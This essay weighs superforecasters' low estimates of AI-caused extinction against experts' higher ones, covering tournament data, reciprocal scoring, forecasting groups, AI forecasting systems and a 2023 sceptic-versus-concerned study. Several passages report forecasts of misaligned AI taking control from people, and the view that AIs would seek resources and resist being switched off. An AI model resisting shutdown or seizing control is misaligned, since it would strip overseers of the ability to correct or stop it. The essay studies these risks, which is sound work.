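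Forecasters would adjust from these starting points, and a good one would probably combine several. But they have little evidence about how far to adjust from each, so two careful people who start in different places may never agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. One cause could be that they choose different comparisons.

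### What general skill can still do

AI specialists have never observed an AI extinction either. The same review finds that too few outcomes are known to check anyone's calibration even on forecasts of when AGI will arrive. If the lack of precedent is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is also a reason to distrust the experts' 3%.

That is a good reason not to rank the superforecasters below the experts because of this objection, but it doesn't justify ranking them above the experts. The lack of precedent also makes a figure below 1% harder to defend, because if neither group can tell how large the risk is, both estimates may be far off.

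A better reason to rank the superforecasters higher is that careful habits of reasoning might carry over even where data do not. Tetlock and colleagues summarise research on shorter-range questions, in which better forecasters weighed opposing considerations, revised their beliefs more as Bayes' rule requires, and distinguished finer degrees of uncertainty. These habits are not specific to elections. Imagine a detailed story in which AI kills everyone in five steps, each with a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story has about a 3% chance of coming true, but a vivid telling can make it seem much likelier, and someone who routinely multiplies probabilities is less likely to be fooled. They are also less likely to underestimate how fast a steady risk accumulates, as people tend to do. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century.

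Tetlock and colleagues add that anyone who gives top forecasters no weight at all must be certain of a complete break between past and future. This seems right, since years of practice at avoiding common errors should help at least a little on a new subject. But direct evidence is limited. In the 25-year study, the nuclear specialists were the most accurate forecasters and came closest to adding up risk over time correctly, but specialists were not significantly more consistent than the others in the statistical test. The researchers also ask whether top forecasters may have adapted to a world of ordinary outcomes, which would make them more likely than other people to misjudge extreme ones.

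In their reply to Taleb, Tetlock and colleagues compared their work to improving human eyesight by 30%, which is worth doing even if people still can't spot predators miles away. The comparison fits AI extinction well. When two forecasters disagree about the risk, it makes sense to prefer the estimate of the one with the better short-range record. But the question may be too distant for either of them to judge, and a better record doesn't show that the risk is low.

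Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. A coin toss is almost exactly like earlier tosses, a car accident is a lot like earlier accidents, and a political crisis is like earlier crises in some ways. Even an election has unique candidates and timing. If events differ only by degree, trust in a forecaster should decline gradually as the subject becomes less familiar, and it need not reach zero for AI.

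This again helps with the ranking, since the group with the record deserves more of whatever trust remains. It does much less to support a figure below 1%, because the true figure would be about 1% or higher if the superforecasters' 0.38% were too low by a factor of 2.6 or more. A 20% difference between reference classes, as in car insurance, is well within that limit, but the three classes for AI extinction differ by a factor of thousands. Skilled forecasters who combined them could reach estimates much closer together than that, but nobody has shown that those estimates would be within a factor of 2.6 of the truth.

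### Whether broader classes can support a figure below one percent

Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock's argument that almost any event, even one that seems unique, belongs to some broader class. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but forecasters could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a country's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Tetlock thinks the same approach works for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

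If he is right, superforecasters have been practising on "unprecedented" events for years. Much of their skill lies in finding several imperfect comparisons and deciding how much weight to give each, and they can do this for AI too. They can also split the question into whether AI becomes far more capable than people, whether people keep control of it, and whether a disaster would reach everyone. Some of these questions have better comparisons than extinction as a whole. Karger and colleagues think ordinary tournaments can help track short-run events that might lead to a catastrophe, provided those events really are its precursors.

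Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparisons people have tried for AI, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, reveal nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That is too strong, since past accidents show how often people overestimate their safeguards. But the comparisons are weakest on the question of control, and a small error there could greatly change the final estimate.

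Still, the use of broader classes is the only one of these defences that produces a number, and so the only one that could support an estimate below 1%. Someone has a reason to put the risk far below 1% if they think the mammal rate is the right comparison, or if they count several hundred transformative technologies and see no reason to treat AI differently. A superforecaster's record would strengthen that reason if it showed skill at choosing comparisons for events like this one, but there are no outcomes that could show this. The case for the low figure therefore rests on the comparison itself, and is equally strong whether or not the person making it has ever made a forecast.

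## Whether forecasters with better scores give lower estimates

Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, but we can check indirectly whether a good record makes them more credible. If skill on ordinary questions brings people closer to the true risk of AI extinction, forecasters with similar records should roughly agree about that risk. More accurate forecasters should also tend to give lower or higher estimates than less accurate ones, depending on whether the true risk is low or high.

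### Accuracy and risk estimates in the tournament

Once 38 of the tournament's questions had outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of these risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. The correlations between forecasters' scores and their estimates for each risk therefore largely measure the same thing, so the lack of a link across several risks is weaker evidence than several independent results would be.

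A result of zero can also hide a real link, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Someone who guessed well about hydrogen prices may have been lucky, and such luck pulls any correlation towards zero. If participants' scores on two such sets of questions had a correlation of 0.25, which is only an assumption, the tournament would show about half of any true correlation (the square root of 0.25). With 169 participants, chance would typically move the result by about 0.08 in either direction. The table shows how strongly a result of exactly zero would then count against links of different strengths. A negative correlation means that more accurate people give lower estimates.

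| True correlation | Expected in the tournament | Odds in favour of no link |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.05 | 1.2 to 1 |
| −0.2 | −0.10 | 2.3 to 1 |
| −0.3 | −0.15 | 6.6 to 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | 190 to 1 |

So the tournament gives good evidence against a strong link but almost none against a weak one. A weak link could still matter because the estimates vary widely. If they typically differ from the average by a factor of about 30, a correlation of −0.2 means that someone one standard deviation more accurate than average gives an estimate about half as high. The tournament can't rule out that possibility or the reverse, that better forecasters give estimates twice as high.

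Forecasters' overall scores might also combine opposite correlations between accuracy and concern about AI, which would cancel out. The experts, who worried more about AI, did better than superforecasters on the AI questions and worse on climate technology. A correlation based only on the AI questions would be more relevant to AI extinction, but it would depend on a few results that mostly had the same cause.

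The participants were all fairly skilled, so perhaps a link between accuracy and estimates would appear in a more varied group. The public was far less accurate, but its estimates don't help here because they changed so much with how the institute asked the question. Depending on which answer we use, the public was either more worried than the superforecasters or much less worried.

The institute plans to look again after 2030, when it can check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction. For now, anyone who says that better forecasters worry less about AI has to rely on the comparison between superforecasters and experts, who were equally accurate in the tournament.

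### Disagreement among superforecasters

All the superforecasters had excellent records when they entered the tournament, but they disagreed about AI. The middle half of their estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2100 reached 1%, so about a quarter of them gave 1% or more.

The extremes were much further apart, with the highest estimate about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. For extinction by 2030, one superforecaster gave an initial estimate of 21.9% in the tournament, while the group's final median was one in a million.

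Even without the extremes, superforecasters disagree so much that some of them must be far off. If one says 1% and another says one in a million, their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. Whatever the true risk is, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 100 or more, and we can't tell which one from their track records.

The 0.38% figure is a median, and medians are usually more accurate than the individual forecasts behind them. This is a good reply to the objection that some superforecasters gave strange answers, but a median doesn't remove an error that most of them share. If most superforecasters expected AI to develop too slowly, for example, their median would reflect that mistake.

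### A group with strong records and a much higher estimate

Three teammates from the forecasting site INFER started Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, and later invited others with very strong records, mostly from the public site Good Judgment Open. A few members are also superforecasters. Samotsvety (2022) gave a 25% chance of a "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100, based on forecasts from 11 members.

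This is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the two questions are different. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals their makers didn't intend take control from people, though people might survive. The takeover question also assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before AI became capable of such a takeover, which makes the estimate somewhat higher than it would be without that assumption.

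Assuming extinction requires a takeover, the difference in wording fully explains the gap between Samotsvety's 25% for takeover and the 0.38% for extinction only if about 1.5% of takeovers would kill everyone. For the extinction risk to be below 1%, fewer than 4% of takeovers would have to kill everyone. Someone might believe this, perhaps because an AI already in control would have little reason to hunt down the last survivors. But no forecaster has a track record of predicting how such an AI would behave.

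Samotsvety also gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters in the survey after the tournament, which defined AGI in nearly the same way, gave 1% for human extinction. Existential catastrophe is again the broader outcome, but Samotsvety clearly thought AGI much more dangerous. It also expected AGI sooner, giving a 32% chance within 20 years, while the superforecasters gave 13% by 2070.

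The way the group formed probably raised its estimates. Some members joined through social connections, which brought in more people from effective altruism. Among the five who had not been highly engaged in that movement before joining, the estimate for a takeover was 14%. Most members had read at least part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. The group had discussed the report section by section over several weeks, so the 11 forecasts are not independent.

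The reading could also have improved their forecasts, since people who have studied an argument for weeks may judge it better than people who first met it in a hurried tournament. Around five members also had some expertise in AI. The member who compiled the forecasts trusted them more than a superforecaster average, but admitted to bias. The group published no reasons with its numbers, so outsiders can't check whether the extra study improved its judgment or just made its members' views more alike.

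Their estimates for a takeover still ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Even the lowest would imply a 1% risk of extinction if a third of takeovers killed everyone. How closely people with good records agree can also vary between dangers that seem similar. When Samotsvety (2024) later estimated other possible precursors of existential risk, three forecasts for biological weapons all fell between 2% and 2.5%, while three for unintentional biological or chemical disasters were 0.8%, 2% and 10%.

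Samotsvety's estimate shows that there are people with excellent scores on both sides, so an outsider needs some other reason to choose between Samotsvety and the superforecasters, such as the time each group spent on AI or the way it chose its members. The estimate doesn't show that the superforecasters are wrong, because the records of Samotsvety's members provide as little evidence about AI takeover as the superforecasters' records do about extinction.

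### AI systems with superforecaster scores

By 2026, AI forecasters could also be compared with human ones. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes systems that guide an ordinary language model through a long research process, with instructions, search tools and helper programs. Alexander used two of them to estimate the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement is encouraging, but all three estimates could be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know until 2040.

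ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems' forecasts with superforecasters' on questions that close soon enough to score. Half of the questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI ranked first, and that it and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI systems had already caught up on the data questions in May. Cassi AI's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which more often call for judgment about one-off events.

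The human scores came from 2024, and the institute warned that its method of comparing them with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, criticised the comparison more strongly. It pointed out that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated very little, although they normally do better when they discuss questions in teams and revise their answers.

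A comparison with recent human forecasts was also nearly a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. People still took the top four individual places. So the best AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on short-range questions, even if ForecastBench's method exaggerates how close they are.

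Market questions have another weakness that matters more for extinction. Forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, could see the market price from ten days before their answers were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with those prices and found that 442 were significantly worse than the price alone. After a correction for the number of tests, none was demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

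ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The baseline models are simpler than the leading systems, which can search for information themselves, so we can't assume that Cassi's system would also do badly without a price. But much of a system's score on the market questions comes from making sensible use of an estimate that other people have already made.

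This is especially true of unlikely events. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. ForecastBench contains many small probabilities, but a system can do well on them by staying near the market price. AI extinction has no market price set by a crowd whose earlier estimates of such events turned out to be right.

### The models' estimates of an AI catastrophe

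In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing weekly risk forecasts from AI models. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and gives probabilities with a short explanation. The published figure is the median of four models' forecasts. On 10 September the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%. The definition of catastrophe is close to the tournament's, since both require the deaths of roughly a tenth of humanity or more.

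| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' estimate for 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters' and nearly the same as the AI experts'. However, the human forecasts are four years older, and superforecasters who had seen the progress since then might give a much higher figure. The time gap can't explain the whole difference, because the experts on the institute's panel gave only 5% in early summer 2026, though they are a different group from the superforecasters.

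A catastrophe is also much more likely than extinction. In 2022 the superforecasters' median for catastrophe was 5.6 times their median for extinction, and the AI experts' was four times. Applying those ratios to the models' 12.3% estimate for catastrophe gives an extinction risk of 2% to 3%. The risk would be below 1% only if fewer than one in twelve catastrophes ended in extinction. The models' forecasts didn't include this calculation, so the result is only a rough estimate of the extinction risk they imply.

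The Forecasting Research Institute says it uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family. It does not select them by their short-range forecasting scores. In September the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. None of them is the Cassi system that led the ForecastBench ranking. A general model may forecast well too, but the parity result is partly based on other systems' forecasts.

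Four models from two companies are also unlikely to make independent mistakes. Their estimates for 2050 still ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. When each model assumed that AI would improve faster over the next six months than it expected, its estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42.

The Forecasting Research Institute takes these forecasts seriously partly because the ForecastBench result gives some reason to think AI may now be the best forecasting method available. That result compares AI only with other forecasters, so even the best available forecasts of rare catastrophes could be poor. The institute describes the automated forecasts as a supplement to asking people. That seems the right role until someone has tested how well such models estimate small probabilities when they have no market price to refer to.

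### Whether the models repeat published estimates

The models' 12.3% is close enough to the AI experts' 12% that the models may be repeating what people have written. They can find the tournament's results by searching the web, and their training data probably included many other estimates. The match doesn't prove copying, since the models also had access to the panel's more recent estimate of 5%.

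A much larger set of models provides better evidence on this. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question had no deadline, and the models could not search the web. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers who had answered the same question had a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 0% and 70%.

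If the models were judging the evidence independently, we would expect more disagreement on such an uncertain question. In their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of human writing, shaped by how developers trained the models. Letting the models reason for longer raised the top of their ranges but barely changed their estimates, which also fits this explanation.

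However, more expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Since expensive models tend to be more capable, this could mean that better judgment leads to higher estimates. But newer models, which also tend to be more capable, did not give higher estimates. More expensive models might instead retain more detail from the published discussion of AI risk.

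If the models mostly average human opinion, their agreement adds little, because 241 models trained on the same surveys aren't independent evidence for 10%. Their average might still be useful, as a crowd's estimate often is. But it would support the higher figure no more than the original human estimates do, and the models' training data also includes the superforecasters' low estimates.

Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still give similar answers. A cheaper experiment would be to show current models invented survey results, some with a median of 0.1% and others with 30%, and measure how much their forecasts change. If the forecasts followed the surveys, the models' scores on ordinary questions would give no reason to prefer their figure to the survey's.

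## Indirect evidence: predicting other people's forecasts, and signs of bias

Participants in the 2022 tournament also predicted how other participants would answer. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, which is one of Clancy's reasons for siding with the superforecasters. The strength of this evidence depends on whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at estimating extinction risk.

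### How reciprocal scoring works

Forecasters try harder when they expect a score, but nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it. Other questions never get an answer at all, such as how many lives a mask mandate would have saved in a country that did not adopt one. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to pay for good answers to both kinds of question:

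1. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Everyone researches the question and submits an estimate.
3. The organiser works out each team's median.
4. Each forecaster earns more the closer their estimate is to the other team's median.

The organiser can pay the prizes without knowing the true answer. If a forecaster expects the other team to be careful and unbiased, their own best guess at the truth is also their best prediction of that team's median, so they should report that guess.

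The scheme can also reward careless answers. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could win by all writing zero, by all copying 100 million from a quick web search, or by all spending weeks on a model and arriving at 500 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, they have to do it too in order to win, provided that careful work leads everyone to the same number.

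Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Each forecaster gets a noisy signal of the true value and wants to be close both to the truth, with weight α, and to the average forecast, with weight π, which depends on the size of the prize. The best report is then:

(α × best guess at the truth + π × best guess at the average forecast) / (α + π)

If people's errors are independent and average out to zero, a forecaster's own signal is their best guess of both the truth and other people's forecasts, so they report it. But if everyone's signal is too low by the same amount, every report will be too low by that amount and nobody will lose money. Someone who notices the shared error also has a reason to go along with it. Suppose they care three times as much about the prize for predicting others' forecasts as about the truth. If they believe a risk is 10% and expect everyone else to say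 1%, they do best by reporting the weighted average, 3.25%.

Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records are well calibrated on many subjects, so a forecaster who wants the prize should not expect them to be biased. For AI extinction, this reply depends on premise 3, that skill on ordinary questions transfers. Their answers to other worries are more convincing. A forecaster might ignore a fact that the other team is unlikely to know, but if each of its 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Organisers can also keep the teams anonymous to make collusion harder.

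The tournament avoided part of the problem by asking two separate questions. As Clancy describes it, participants gave their own estimates and predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. Someone who believed the risk was 10% could report 10% and still win by correctly predicting that others would say 1%.

### What the experiments tested

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to get closest to the actual outcomes, and another by trying to get closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, the organisers drew the winners at random.

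On the main measure, people who tried to match the superforecasters were as accurate as people who tried to match the outcomes, and both groups beat the controls. On a broader measure that also scored the ranges people gave, those trying to match the superforecasters did slightly worse than those trying to match the outcomes.

This is good evidence that the method motivates people about as well as ordinary scoring does, at least on questions less than four weeks ahead. But the experiment compared ways of paying forecasters, while Clancy's argument compares the forecasters themselves and requires that those who are best at predicting others' forecasts are also closest to the truth. Some evidence links the two skills on short-range questions, but nobody has been able to test the link over decades.

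Karger and colleagues also tried the method on questions whose answers can't be checked. In August 2020, two teams, each with about a dozen top forecasters, estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83.

They also forecast total deaths if policy didn't change, and these forecasts could be checked later. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, but the US reported just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the US had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The forecasters agreed about policies but still greatly underestimated deaths. One pandemic can't show that such people usually underestimate catastrophes, but it does show that rewarding them for agreeing with other skilled forecasters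 doesn't prevent it.

In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. The average difference was about 15%, which is too small to matter when the estimates of superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament differ by a factor of eight.

### Better predictors gave lower estimates

The table shows the estimates of human extinction from any cause by 2100. Clancy takes the figures for the best and worst fifths from the tournament's report.

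| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Whole group | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 1% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 6% | 32% |

The estimates for AI show a similar pattern. Experts in the best fifth put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole.

The case for trusting the best fifth is that they seem to understand their opponents better. Someone who understands both sides and still finds the risk low seems more credible than someone who can't imagine why anyone would disagree. Giving such people more weight is sensible in many disputes, but the same pattern could appear whatever the true risk is.

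People often overestimate how much others agree with them. Suppose the median estimate is 1% and each participant guesses that it is the geometric mean of 1% and their own estimate. Someone who believes 16% will guess 4%, which is 3 percentage points too high. Someone who believes 0.06% will guess about 0.25%, which is only 0.75 points too low. If the organiser measures errors in percentage points, the person with the higher estimate gets a much worse score, even though both guesses are wrong by a factor of four. People with high estimates would then fill the bottom fifth of the scores even if the true risk were 16%.

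Karger and colleagues report in their journal paper on the tournament that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. This fits the idea that the proponents assumed others shared their worries. Misjudging other people's opinions may count against their judgement in general, but they could still be right about the danger.

The best predictors gave estimates well below their own groups' medians, so being near the middle doesn't fully explain their accuracy. The experts among them gave 1.1%, while the median expert gave 6%. Their accuracy may partly reflect whom they had to predict. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years. An expert who knew how they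 reason would have scored well, and might also have shared their low estimates.

The tournament's resolved questions provide a rough test of whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting others' forecasts, but the two groups tied on the 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute scored. People's accuracy on those questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, while their skill at predicting others' forecasts had a strong one. The two skills therefore can't be very closely related, although 38 questions are too few to rule out a moderate link.

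Predicting others' forecasts will also become easier, even if no one understands the risk better. As *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out, anyone entering a similar tournament now can start from the published medians and make small adjustments. Forecasts might then converge only because everyone had looked up the same numbers. This may already have happened to some extent in 2022. The briefing material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%. A participant who had learned nothing else about the subject could have used 5% both as an estimate and as a prediction of what the experts would say.

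### Whether the experts lean high

Clancy finds evidence of general pessimism in forecasts of natural disasters, such as asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions, that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The third of participants most worried about AI gave such a disaster a 0.14% chance by 2100, and the least worried third gave it 0.01%. A gap this large suggests that some people give higher numbers for any kind of disaster.

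If the most worried participants give every risk 14 times the probability that the least worried give it, this habit alone could account for more than the eightfold gap over AI extinction. But if they add a small amount to every risk, the 0.13 percentage points they added here would barely change an estimate of 3%. One question isn't enough to tell which habit they have. Some participants may simply have used 0.1% to mean "very unlikely".

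The higher figure isn't clearly wrong, either. Geologists know of two volcanic eruptions of the largest class in the last 100,000 years, at Toba in Indonesia and Taupō in New Zealand. At that rate, the chance of another by 2100 is about 0.16%. The worried third's estimate would be about right if nearly every such eruption killed a tenth of today's population by ruining harvests, and the other third's would be right if about one in sixteen did. The true figure could easily be between the two, which would make the worried third's estimate too high and the other third's too low.

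Some people also interpreted the questions about natural causes differently. One superforecaster raised an estimate of natural extinction risk from 0.01% to 2% after the organisers confirmed that an alien invasion would count. A few such answers would not change a median much, but they show that a high estimate can come from taking an odd possibility seriously.

The comparison also divides people into thirds by how much they worried about AI, and each third could include both experts and superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the experts with the superforecasters, their medians for natural extinction were almost identical. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups also expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. If the experts are too pessimistic, it seems to be mainly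 about more distant, human-caused dangers.

The journal paper's main evidence of bias also concerns the time horizon of forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long run because embarrassing feedback was far away. The pattern also fits a sincere belief that today's AI is fairly safe and that a much more capable AI would not be. A doctor can likewise sincerely expect a smoker to be fine next year and seriously ill in thirty years. To tell these explanations apart, we would need the same people's forecasts for the intermediate years, when their view implies visible trouble and someone can still check the forecasts.

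Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection raises estimates. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce that belief. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate of doom can also signal commitment to the cause. In a survey, 44% of the tournament's experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risks, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

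Agreement among people who work on AI safety is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, since many of them joined the field because they already agreed. This doesn't show that they are wrong, because people would also join if the arguments were good. AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on safety, gave a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That covers more than extinction, but it suggests that the experts' 3% does not come only from a small, committed group.

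Narayanan and Kapoor think selection may also affect forecasters, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism and people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. If so, the superforecasters' 0.38% could also be too high. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that those who want governments to restrict people's freedom must justify the high estimates. That may be a reasonable rule for policy, but it makes their list a poor guide to whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

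They also argue that logarithmic scoring rewards caution near zero, because the penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is infinite. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of their range.

That goes too far. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. Reporting the average, about 0.51%, gives the best expected score, and reporting 5% gives a worse one. The same is true of the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the incentive is to report the average, but they still object that the median, 0.01% in this example, may be closer to what we mean by a belief. For someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, though, the average is more useful.

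The tournament used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, so the logarithmic score gave participants no direct reason to raise their estimates for 2100. It could have raised those estimates only through habits that participants had picked up elsewhere.

### Whether the superforecasters lean low

The superforecasters also had a habit of expecting little change, which forecasting contests tend to reward. This habit makes any sudden break with the past look unlikely, including one that is really coming. A forecaster can't tell by introspection whether the belief that things usually change slowly is a lesson from experience or a bias.

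Many superforecasters also knew little about AI in 2022. One participant recalled that many of the others suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. This participant could not get them to look closely enough at the evidence to see why someone might disagree, and later admitted being unprepared to make the case. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes a sceptic who wrote, while forecasting the price of computing power, "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here".

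This kind of ignorance can also make an estimate too high, because people who know little about a technology can overestimate what it will do. But the superforecasters repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and someone who doubts that AI will become powerful will usually think it less dangerous.

The number of participants on each side may also have mattered. Only two AI specialists answered one optional question about AI computing power, compared with 33 superforecasters. Participants who could see mostly sceptical forecasts, and who earned money by predicting the median, had little reason to defend an unpopular view at length.

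Several participants later described very uneven effort. One, who believed the organisers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that one member thought humanity could die out only if God decided to end the world. Another saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. These are informal recollections, and another participant found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

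A few absurd answers have little effect on a median, but it becomes unreliable when many people quickly write down a tiny number because extinction sounds far-fetched, or 5% because the briefing material mentions it. Poor effort also weakens reciprocal scoring, which relies on forecasters believing that others are working carefully. If Bob has seen that Anna rarely reads the material, he can try to predict her answer without modeling pandemics.

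Such carelessness could have affected the experts too, so we can't use it to judge which median is further from the truth. But it weakens the claim that the superforecasters rejected the experts' arguments after considering them carefully. The institute's next study gave a smaller group much more time to consider the arguments.

### The 2023 attempt to find the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The concerned participants, whom Open Philanthropy staff had recommended or approved, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Several of them had strong public track records on short-range questions.

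The sceptics first read the main arguments for concern and questioned specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the typical concerned participant spent 31 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that the sceptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, so low effort can't explain their low estimates.

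The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
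| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. These three were therefore mostly responding to the news. Not counting one who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

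The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so these figures don't show how a typical superforecaster would respond to 80 hours of study. The 0.12% is also not independent support for the tournament's 0.38%, since only people who had already given less than 1% could join as sceptics. But the project makes it less likely that the sceptics had just never heard the arguments. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as that side did.

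The two sides largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. Their disagreement also wasn't mainly about how hard it would be to kill the last survivors. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was still 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

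The disagreement was about what would happen after AI became that capable. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that a disaster would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that people would notice dangers and respond, and that AIs might have no reason to harm anyone. The concerned group thought that avoiding disaster depended on many things going right. They expected AIs with very different goals to seek resources and resist being switched off, because those steps are useful for almost any goal, and they expected competition to make companies careless.

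The two groups disagreed about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they were more willing to accept arguments that went beyond the available data. Forecasters' records on elections can't show which approach works better for AI extinction, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with many past cases, which suit the sceptics' approach.

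Even the sceptics did not treat their estimates as reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### What could narrow the gap by 2030

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 events that might happen by 2030 and change people's minds. They turned the 33 most promising into questions, and participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if that event happened.

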